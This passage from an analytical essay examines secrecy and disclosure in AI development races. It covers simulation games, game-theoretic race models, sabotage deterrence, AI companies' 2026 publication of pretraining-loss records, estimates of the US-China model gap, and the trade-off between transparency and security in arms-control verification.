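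Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe what three facilitators noticed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Secrets were hard to keep, and theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. The success of a secret project often depended on whether a team could hack its rivals or keep them out.

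Deception was also common. In most games, players publicly condemned the kind of thing they did in private. A team might sign a treaty against advancing the most powerful AI and secretly continue that research. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator would then secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not. Cheating was harder when players had put more effort into verification, but teams rarely prioritized audits.

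In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The trigger was often the discovery, through published research or spying, that the rival really was ahead, rather than the suspicion assumed in models of preventive war. A leader would therefore have good reason to hide its progress, but a successful theft late in the game could suddenly change who was ahead, which often made the situation less stable. Companies almost always raced each other when all research was public, so openness did not calm the competition either.

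The facilitators also noticed that military build-ups could be less destabilising than cyber build-ups. They suggest this may be because armies grow in public, while teams could develop cyber power in secret. If so, hidden strength alarmed players more than visible strength. But players also saw cyber attacks as breaking fewer norms, so teams may have been more willing to use them.

These observations are useful for generating ideas, but they are weak evidence about how governments would behave. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote about what they had seen. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account depends on memory. They had also often compared experiences. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations.

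The rules may also have produced some of the behaviour. Players who have a secret-action option are likely to use it, and a facilitator who asks them privately whether they will honour a treaty reminds them that they can cheat. No comparison group played without secrecy, and the facilitators did not systematically measure what teams believed about their rivals. Players also had less reason for caution than real leaders. In almost every game, the facilitators offered them the option of delaying the final technology because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

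### Doubt created on purpose

Few experiments of this kind involve people who make decisions about war, and none can reproduce the stakes. They also rarely study what happens when one side deliberately creates doubt about a weapon the other side fears. The senders in the number game chose to stay silent, but the receivers could not attack them. Quek's students could go to war, but the computer hid the costs, and nobody could choose to reveal them. Players of *Intelligence Rising* could both hide a dangerous technology and attack a rival, but there was no comparison group to show what difference the secrecy made.

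A more direct test would have pairs of people play a version of Baliga and Sjöström's game. One player would decide whether to arm and whether to admit inspectors, and the other would decide whether to attack. In a comparison group, any weapons would be visible. If the model is right, hiding weapons should, under some conditions, lead to less arming but more attacks. The experiment could also show whether armed players stay silent for fear of seeming dangerous, which the model assumes but which is seldom clear from historical records. The players could include military officers and diplomats as well as students, to see whether professional experience changes how people interpret silence.

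## Models of AI races in which progress is hidden

A state racing to build a powerful AI system must decide how much of its progress to show its rival. Keeping the rival uncertain may give the state an advantage, but this doesn't mean the world is safer when both sides are uncertain, because secrecy that helps one state win may also make an accident more likely.

In the models of deterrence and preventive war, the main danger was an attack. Models of technology races add the danger that the technology itself causes a disaster for everyone. Each side can go faster by taking less care, and it decides how much care to take based on how close it thinks its rival is.

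### When the better performer always wins

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) warned early on that knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger. In their model, the side whose capability minus safety effort is highest always wins, and only the winner's safety effort affects the chance of disaster. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) built a more general model that includes this one as an extreme case. The numbers in the following example come from their formulas.

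Suppose each of two states has a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Each chooses a safety effort between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its technology works without disaster if it wins. Each state values a safe win at 1 and both a disaster and losing to the rival at 0.

If both states' capabilities are public, a state that leads by 0.3 can make a safety effort of only 0.3. If it made a greater effort, its rival could win by making none. With an effort of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. A state that leads by 1 or more can make a full safety effort and still win.

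If each state knows only its own capability, it sets its safety effort at half that capability, whoever it faces. If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, because cutting safety effort by 0.1 would raise a state's chance of winning by only about 5 percentage points, too little to make up for the added risk.

Averaged over all possible pairs of states, the chance of disaster is zero when neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public. Public knowledge is dangerous here because closely matched rivals learn how close they are.

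Whether secrecy benefits the leader depends on the size of its lead. If capabilities are private, a state with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety effort of 0.75, beats any weaker rival and expects a payoff of 0.75. If capabilities are public and its rival has 1.4, it can make a safety effort of only 0.1 and still win, so it expects 0.1. If its rival instead has 0.2, it can be fully safe and expects 1. This leader therefore does better under secrecy if its lead is less than 0.75, and better when capabilities are public if its lead is larger.

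### When luck matters too

Research involves luck, so a small lead may not decide a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues write a state's performance as *k* = *x* − *s*, its capability minus its safety effort, and give state 1 this chance of winning:

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

The number *m*, the race's decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.5 in performance wins 62% of the time at *m* = 1 and 99% of the time at *m* = 10.

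The model also varies enmity (η), or how much a state minds losing to its rival. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets a payoff of 1 − η. With an enmity of 0.9, the loser gets 0.1, so it only slightly prefers a safe defeat to a disaster.

The next table uses this level of enmity and assumes both capabilities are public. Its entries follow from the model's payoffs and chance of winning.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.5 wins | Chance of disaster if capabilities are equal | Chance of disaster if one state's capability is higher by 1 |
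|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 92% | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 78% | 9% |

When luck matters a lot, even equal rivals take full care, because taking less would hardly improve their chances of winning. As luck matters less, equal rivals become reckless, but a state that is far ahead remains fully or almost fully careful. Most of the remaining danger then comes from the trailing state, which takes little care and occasionally wins.

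Public knowledge therefore makes closely matched states less careful, but it makes states that are far apart in capability compete less. When capabilities are private, a weak state cannot tell whether it faces a near-equal or a rival it cannot catch, so it cuts corners on safety in both cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge over much of the range of decisiveness. As decisiveness falls, closely matched states that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, while weak states that don't know their rivals' capabilities change their behaviour slowly. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous only when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time.

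The modeled race is still safest when no state knows even its own capability, but no policy could produce that condition, since a government usually has some idea of what its own scientists can do. The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was possible, and they had begun to prioritize secrecy and speed. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the effort. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, he "would have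 done nothing for the bomb".

Their evidence on information is less convincing. They treat the missile race of the late 1950s as a case of private information, in which the United States built up its arsenal because it wrongly thought it was behind. The space race, which began with Sputnik, is their case of public information between close rivals. But both races involved much the same Soviet rocket, and if information about that rocket can count as either public or private, the cases cannot be used to test the model.

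Nobody has measured *m* for AI. In their summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories were publishing their results while still investing in safety, which suggests the race was not very decisive. They also think states that expect rapid progress probably see the race as decisive. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Many developers now expect it much sooner, so by this reasoning the case for openness is weaker than it was.

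### The lag before rivals see an internal model

In these models, each state chooses its safety effort once. In a long race, rivals can also respond to each other. Visibility then has a different use, because a state may agree to slow down if it would notice the other side speeding up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can avoid this risk by "pacing", or keeping their systems level with safety research.

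In one version, each firm deploys its AI systems a fixed time after building them, and rivals see a system only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore builds a lead before its rival can respond, and a longer delay makes that lead larger.

Suppose, for example, that safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, that a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 22% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that firms discount the future at 30% a year. The paper's formulas then give the longest lag at which both firms would be willing to keep pacing.

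| Yearly rate of disaster when systems are ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 4% | Pacing cannot last at any lag |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7% | About 2 years |
| 8% | About 3.5 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

At a rate of 6% and a lag of two years, each firm's future is worth 4.00 times its current yearly profit if both pace. If one firm secretly races while the other paces, the racing firm's multiple rises to 4.16. Both firms can work this out, and neither can see what the other is building, so both race. Each then gets a multiple of 3.85, which is less than if both had paced.

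Greater visibility makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. However short the lag, both firms could still end up racing, because a firm that expects its rival to race may do best to race too. When the rate of disaster is 4%, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so they would race even with full visibility. The model includes only the firms' lost profits, and a government that also cared about deaths would be willing to pace at lower rates of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research.

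In the model, a system brings neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. But if systems can speed up research or cause accidents before release, a hidden lead is worth more to the firm that has it, and a disaster could happen before the rival knows there is a race.

### How quickly news of a stop arrives

Delays in learning that a rival has stopped can also keep a race from ending. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger lasts as long as either continues. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would want to stop even if its rival's technology advanced no further.

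If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. In one of the paper's examples, both firms would already gain by stopping together, which would give each 10 times its current profit. Racing forever is worth 1.2, and stopping when the rival never finds out is worth 0.7. Both firms can keep racing forever if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average.

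An average delay of 15 units is long in this example, because disaster strikes after one unit of racing on average. The rival has only about a 6% chance of learning of the stop before a disaster. Even that chance is just enough to make stopping first worthwhile, because stopping together is so much better than racing. Quite poor monitoring might therefore be enough when both sides agree that continuing is very dangerous.

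Better monitoring can make a race harder to stop if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only about a one-in-twelve chance that the other would ever be willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped travels slowly, the two could still agree to stop on the same date, since a firm that waited for confirmation would have to keep racing for a long time. If news is somewhat faster, a firm loses little by waiting for confirmation, so each waits for the other and both race until disaster. If news is very fast, stopping first can be worthwhile, because a rival willing to stop would follow almost immediately. In the paper's example, stopping is impossible when the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units of time, but possible when it is shorter or longer.

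The hidden information here is whether a rival has stopped, not how advanced it is. A state could therefore make a pause work without revealing its methods or capabilities, if it could show that it had stopped.

### Safety warnings that reveal progress

Most of these models fix in advance what rivals can see. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) places *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (Biais, Landier and Vives, 2026) among them. Ding's own model lets a laboratory choose whether to speak.

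In this model, a laboratory has found proof that its AI has a dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in widely used software. A public warning would let others protect themselves. But advanced laboratories make such discoveries more often, so a rival may conclude from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. This gives the laboratory a reason to stay silent, similar to that of the armed state in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

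In Ding's example, 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory. If laboratories had to publish every finding, the rival would always speed up. When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories have more to lose and stay silent more often, with 18% issuing a warning compared with 28% of less advanced ones. A warning is then exactly 60% likely to come from an advanced laboratory, so the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up 61% of the time.

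Rewarding laboratories for warnings can make matters worse. When a larger reward raises the reporting rates to 33% and 50%, the rival speeds up after every warning, and warnings slightly increase the chance of an accident instead of slightly reducing it. It works better to let laboratories also warn defenders without the rival knowing. Some advanced laboratories then use this confidential channel, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

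Ding also shows that warnings reduce the risk of an accident whenever the laboratory gives them only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Giving a warning has drawbacks for the laboratory, so it would not give one that made such an accident more likely. The argument fails if the laboratory wants publicity, or if a faster race mainly endangers other people.

### What leaders and laggards want rivals to believe

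Ding's result depends on the rival being able to catch up. If the rival could not, news of the leader's progress would discourage it, and the leader would want to publish that news. A leader therefore has most reason to hide its progress when its lead is narrow, as in the example where public knowledge helped only a state that led by more than 0.75.

There is some evidence that rivals do sprint in response to news. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. A leader may also hide its methods to prevent copying, but it can still announce its results, much as the United States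 revealed stealth aircraft while hiding how they worked.

A laggard may keep racing even after the leader shows its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race or pause. For some combinations of risk and lead, the leader pauses because it fears disaster, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. A leader in this position would have reason to hide its pause.

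The laggard's choice depends on how far behind it is. In the earlier case, where the better performer always wins, an enmity of 0.5 means that a state gets half the value of a win if its rival wins safely. A laggard that trails by 1 does best if the leader knows it, because the leader then takes full care and the laggard gets 0.5. If the laggard exaggerates its capability and the leader believes the gap is only 0.2, the leader cuts its safety effort to 0.4. The laggard still loses, and its expected payoff falls to 0.2.

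A laggard that trails by only 0.1 benefits if the leader overestimates the gap. If the leader knows the true gap, its safety effort is 0.2 and the laggard's expected payoff is 0.1. If the leader thinks the gap is 0.5, it makes the maximum safety effort, and the laggard can overtake it with a safety effort of just under 0.9. This makes an admission of weakness hard to believe, since the most dangerous laggards would gain most from making one. A state that really is far behind may need to offer proof before its rival will slow down.

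Laggards may still exaggerate their progress for reasons that these models leave out, such as keeping investors and allies, or deterring an attack, as Khrushchev hoped to do. As his example also shows, this can backfire if a richer rival in the lead responds by speeding up.

### Threatening sabotage and promising restraint

A leader may also hide its progress because it fears sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this fear as a deterrent. Under what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, no state should try to gain dominance through AI, because each would expect its rivals to disable the project by cyberattack or by striking its data centres.

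The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can see each other's progress fairly well. Suppose states sabotage 80% of projects that cross an agreed line, but also 20% of projects that do not. Crossing the line then raises the chance of sabotage by 60 percentage points. If poor information changes these figures to 50% and 40%, crossing the line raises the chance by only 10 points, and a state gets little protection by staying below it. States would also have to agree on where the line was, which is harder for AI because its progress is more gradual and less obvious than a weapons test.

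A state well short of the line would want to prove it, while one about to cross would want to hide that fact, so rivals would have reason to treat secrecy as a sign that a state is about to cross. But a government with no plan to cross may also keep its project hidden because of the transparency-security trade-off.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a different way for the United States to avoid a preventive attack, which is to convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Inspectors cannot confirm intent, so the paper looks at ways to make such a promise credible. These include public commitments that would harm the United States if broken, and measures that would make an attack on other countries' sovereignty difficult or impossible.

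They identify two problems with costly promises. First, if AI made the United States far more powerful, a penalty that seems large today might no longer matter, so an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait and then break its word. Second, even a sincere promise may fail to reassure, because new leaders may take office or the same leaders may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

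Patell and Guest argue that restraint is easier to demonstrate if adversaries are unsure whether AI can bring dominance at all, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it against them. Suppose an adversary gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. It would then put the chance of being attacked at 12.5%. If it would launch a preventive war at any chance above 10%, the United States would only have to lower the third estimate from 50% to 40%. If the adversary were certain that the first two were true, the United States would have to lower the third to 10%.

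The two proposals therefore require different degrees of visibility. Threats of sabotage work only if rivals can see each other's progress, whereas American promises are easier to believe when there is some doubt about American progress. But doubt helps only if the adversary would otherwise be sure that the United States was close to dominance. If the United States was far from dominance, opacity could make the adversary more afraid. And if the adversary in this example would go to war over a 1% chance of destruction, it would attack despite its uncertainty.

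### Companies, spies and gradual gains

Most of these models have two players, but several companies in more than one country are developing advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that computing power and talent are concentrated in very few places. The number of competitors can still change the result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

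Companies also make it harder to say who is keeping progress secret. A government may not know what its own companies have built, and a company may publish results that its government would have preferred to hide. Foreign governments may not distinguish between a state and its companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as part of American state power.

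Spying is a more serious omission, because it can inform one state and not the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare cases in which both states have the same kind of information, and leave spying and voluntary disclosure to later work. Their first example can be extended to include a spy. Suppose one state has a capability of 1.5 and the other has 1.4, and each knows only its own. They choose safety efforts of 0.75 and 0.70, and the stronger state wins. If the weaker state secretly learned the other's capability, it could win by lowering its own safety effort to just under 0.65. Spying would then change the winner while making a disaster only slightly more likely. A state that suspected spying would have to plan as though its rival knew its capability.

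Spies can also steal the technology itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A leader that hides its progress may therefore lose its lead without knowing it, and base its safety decisions on a gap that no longer exists.

The objection that AI will bring gradual gains instead of a single prize applies mainly to the models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, firms earn profits throughout the race that depend on how far ahead or behind they are. Gradual gains should make losing less costly, which lowers enmity and leads states to take more care. They should also make secrecy harder, since a state cannot profit from most AI systems without using them, and using them gives rivals something to observe. The exception is a system that a developer uses only to improve its next one.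 Its benefits could accumulate for months before outsiders saw anything, and a racing state would most want to hide this kind of progress.

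## What AI developers and governments disclose and withhold

At the end of 2026, two leading American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had internal models far stronger than anything they had released, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios. More than two dozen sources described the debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted to keep future ones for internal use only.

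Foreign governments could learn that these models existed without spying, because the companies had publicized some of the results. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The models are what Pozen calls shallow secrets. Rivals know that the companies are withholding something, and roughly what it can do, but they cannot examine it.

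### Two companies publish their progress

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing it.

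Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The record also includes an internal model from November with a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. At the recent pace, a drop of that size takes about two months.

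The acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests, without certainty, that OpenAI was making up for lost time. A rival government that extrapolated METR's trend would expect much faster progress than one that read the same record but accepted gw's explanation.

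Anthropic responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that laboratories rarely share such data, and he published Anthropic's own record in return. Within hours, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the details in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The table gives some of its figures, including scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

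| Anthropic model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (public) | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (public) | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (public) | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The internal model from September scored higher than Fable 5.2, which became publicly available in November. Anthropic's best public score rose by 9.5 points between June and November. At that pace, the latest internal model's 6.9-point lead equals three to four months of progress.

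Neither record explains how the companies built their models. Nobody can compare the two companies' losses directly, because OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. Loss also doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it improves by trial and error. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, so a rival that saw only the losses would have ranked it above o1, but it scored 137.

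A developer could also manipulate such figures to look weaker. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that a company can make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To score worse on ability tests, it would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors might catch the lie. This safeguard is weaker for internal models, because a company loses no sales when they test badly.

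### What outsiders can work out

Anyone can pay to test a released model, and anyone can download the weights of the leading Chinese models (the numbers a model learns in training) and run or modify those models. But the weights do not show how the developer produced them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with its full data recipe.

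Released weights can also understate what a developer can build. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 after reducing the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of this unusually frank for a product launch. The company could presumably have kept a version with stronger hacking skills.

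Company finances show the scale of AI development. Anthropic is now a listed company, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Satellites can photograph the data centres this money pays for, and analysts can use a site's cooling equipment and power supply to estimate roughly how many chips it can run.

It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 500 trillion useful operations a second, could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. From above, the site would look much the same whether it was training one large model, training ten smaller ones or answering customers' questions.

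Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that people often overestimate how much computing power the company uses to train a model. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now drive most of the improvement in models, and satellite images don't show algorithms. A government that relied on images of Anthropic's buildings might therefore overestimate the size of its training runs and still underestimate what its models can do.

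### The gap between American and Chinese models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag of a model with downloadable weights as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better downloadable model comes out, so the figure depends heavily on release dates.

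Other comparisons give somewhat different results. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first became available on 23 October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that it scored 55 on another index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In September Mozilla put the lag of open models at about four months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the lag in hacking skills was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model now matches an Anthropic model from June on three new tests, although neither completed the institute's hardest test.

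All these figures compare models available outside the companies that built them, and Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's data allow a rough correction for its own internal models. Fable 5.1, which matched Kimi K3.1 Pro in Raschka's comparison, scored 174.6 on Anthropic's index, 11.7 points below the internal model from November. At the pace of Anthropic's public models in 2026, 11.7 points is about six months of progress, twice the gap between public models.

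But this estimate assumes that no Chinese developer has anything better than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If one had an internal model three and a half months ahead of it, the gap between the two countries' best systems would be about two and a half months, and a six-month lead would eliminate the gap. The estimate also leaves out classified programmes in both countries and any stronger model at OpenAI or Google.

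If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing their strongest models, Chinese developers would probably match the last public American ones within months, even if the American companies' unreleased models were pulling further ahead. Chinese officials who relied on public scores might then think they had caught up when they were falling further behind. In the race models, that mistake can be dangerous because states that believe they are close to their rivals may take less care.

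Governments also run their own tests. In July 2026 NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gives the results of a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while unnamed leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Three days before the assessment came out, the state newspaper China Daily had publicised better results for the model in *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026).

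Each side therefore publicised results that suited it. The testers probably weren't trying to make Chinese models look weak, since the British institute later reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5. But these tests can only measure what a developer lets outsiders use. An intelligence agency that wanted to know about Moonshot's internal models would need other sources.

### Whether any government wants the doubt

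Secrecy about AI counts as strategic opacity only if a government wants others to be unsure what its country has. Companies keep most of their secrets because revealing their methods would help competitors, which was the concern Pachocki mentioned when OpenAI published its record.

Developers can have commercial reasons for openness as well as for secrecy. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) suggests in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help it compete with closed American systems.

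Companies also keep weights secret to prevent theft, but they can still disclose what their models can do. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Four days later, Anthropic published its internal models' scores.

Fear of accidents and misuse explains other decisions, including Moonshot's choice to weaken its model's hacking skills and the reluctance of American staff to release their strongest systems. This fear would remain even if the United States and China were not rivals.

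The two American companies published their records as part of a campaign for developers to slow down together. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei called for this in September 2026, and the leaders of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, soon voiced support. Publishing the records was an act of transparency, though safety may not have been the only motive, because a strong internal model also impresses investors.

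*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) quotes an American agency's advice to restrict access to some model weights if the government judges that the risks of making them widely available outweigh the benefits. That policy limits who can use a model, but Beijing could still know exactly how good it was. Tran also argues that states may "deliberately cultivate ambiguity" about AI. South Korea, Singapore and India, for example, put off commitments to American or Chinese technology so that they can keep working with both. This is closer to ambiguity of intent, because the doubt is about which side they will choose.

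None of this evidence includes an order, doctrine or statement in which American or Chinese officials say they want the other side to be unsure about their country's AI. This absence is only weak evidence that no such policy exists, since a classified programme would leave few public traces. A government could also benefit from its companies' secrecy without having asked for it. Clearer evidence of such a policy would be a government stopping a company from publishing its test scores because of what a rival would learn from them.

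Foreign governments may not distinguish a company's secrecy from its government's. Some Chinese military researchers treat Google DeepMind's abilities as American state power, and they might also take a company's silence for state policy. Observers may have made a similar mistake when they took Saddam's obstruction of inspectors for a bluff.

### Staff, investors and reporting laws

Companies find it hard to keep this kind of secret. Mills's sources revealed a dispute that neither company had announced, and gw pieced together an account of OpenAI's research from public remarks and common knowledge in the field. A foreign intelligence service could do the same and add whatever its spies had stolen. Companies also need revenue, which gives them a reason to release strong models or at least tell investors about them.

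Public praise for one company can put pressure on another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing its record "at a real cost to itself" and quoted the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who told the company this was "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic published its own record four days later, and some people then called on Google to do the same. This looks a little like unraveling, but each company chose which figures to publish, and for now outsiders largely have to trust them.

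California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. In the documents they publish, developers can redact trade secrets and details that could harm national security. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and 凤凰网 notes that New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. If McCandlish is right about Anthropic's training runs, many of the strongest models of 2026 may fall below it. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

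The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. But Tran argues that the act's confidentiality rules favour companies. Article 78 permits disclosure only when it is "strictly necessary", a phrase the act does not define, and a company can claim trade secrecy with little evidence.

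China requires companies to file their algorithms with the state and to undergo security assessments that officials can audit. The Chinese government may therefore know a good deal about Chinese models that the US government does not. Reporting laws like these mostly inform a country's own regulators. The EU AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

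## What opacity does to verification, from arms control to AI

Suppose that 10% of the states in an arms agreement cheat, and that every cheater refuses inspection. If only 5% of compliant states also refuse, a refusal is strong evidence of cheating. Out of 1,000 states, 100 cheaters and 45 compliant states would refuse, so a refusing state would have a 69% chance of being a cheater. But if 80% of compliant states refuse because they value opacity, 720 of them would refuse along with the 100 cheaters, and the chance would fall to 12%.

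Opacity therefore helps cheats hide and keeps honest states from proving their innocence. In the second case, a government that punished every refusal would punish about seven honest states for each cheat.

One answer is to penalize refusal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the parties can presume guilt from a lack of cooperation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a violation in itself. Honest states would then refuse less often, but those that most value opacity might not join at all, as Israel has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and resisted a ban on producing bomb material. Pressure to cooperate can also backfire. Iraq's admissions brought more suspicion, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model a demand for inspections can lead a state to arm.

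### When inspectors see too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an honest state might refuse to give a rival access because access that proves compliance may also show the rival how to win a war. They use this transparency-security trade-off to explain why states make so few arms control agreements. Fear of secret cheating cannot explain this by itself, they argue, because a state can usually prove it is not arming by giving its rival enough access.

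In their model, state B can arm, and state A can respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. Both would do better with a deal in which B stays unarmed and A gives it better terms in return. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. If it stays closed, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that A's own intelligence detects a programme in a given period, λ is the programme's chance of success in that period, and k is its cost. S is the total gain from having a deal, W is what B could get once armed, V is what B would get if A caught it, and δ discounts later gains. The left side is the reward that B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what B hopes to gain.

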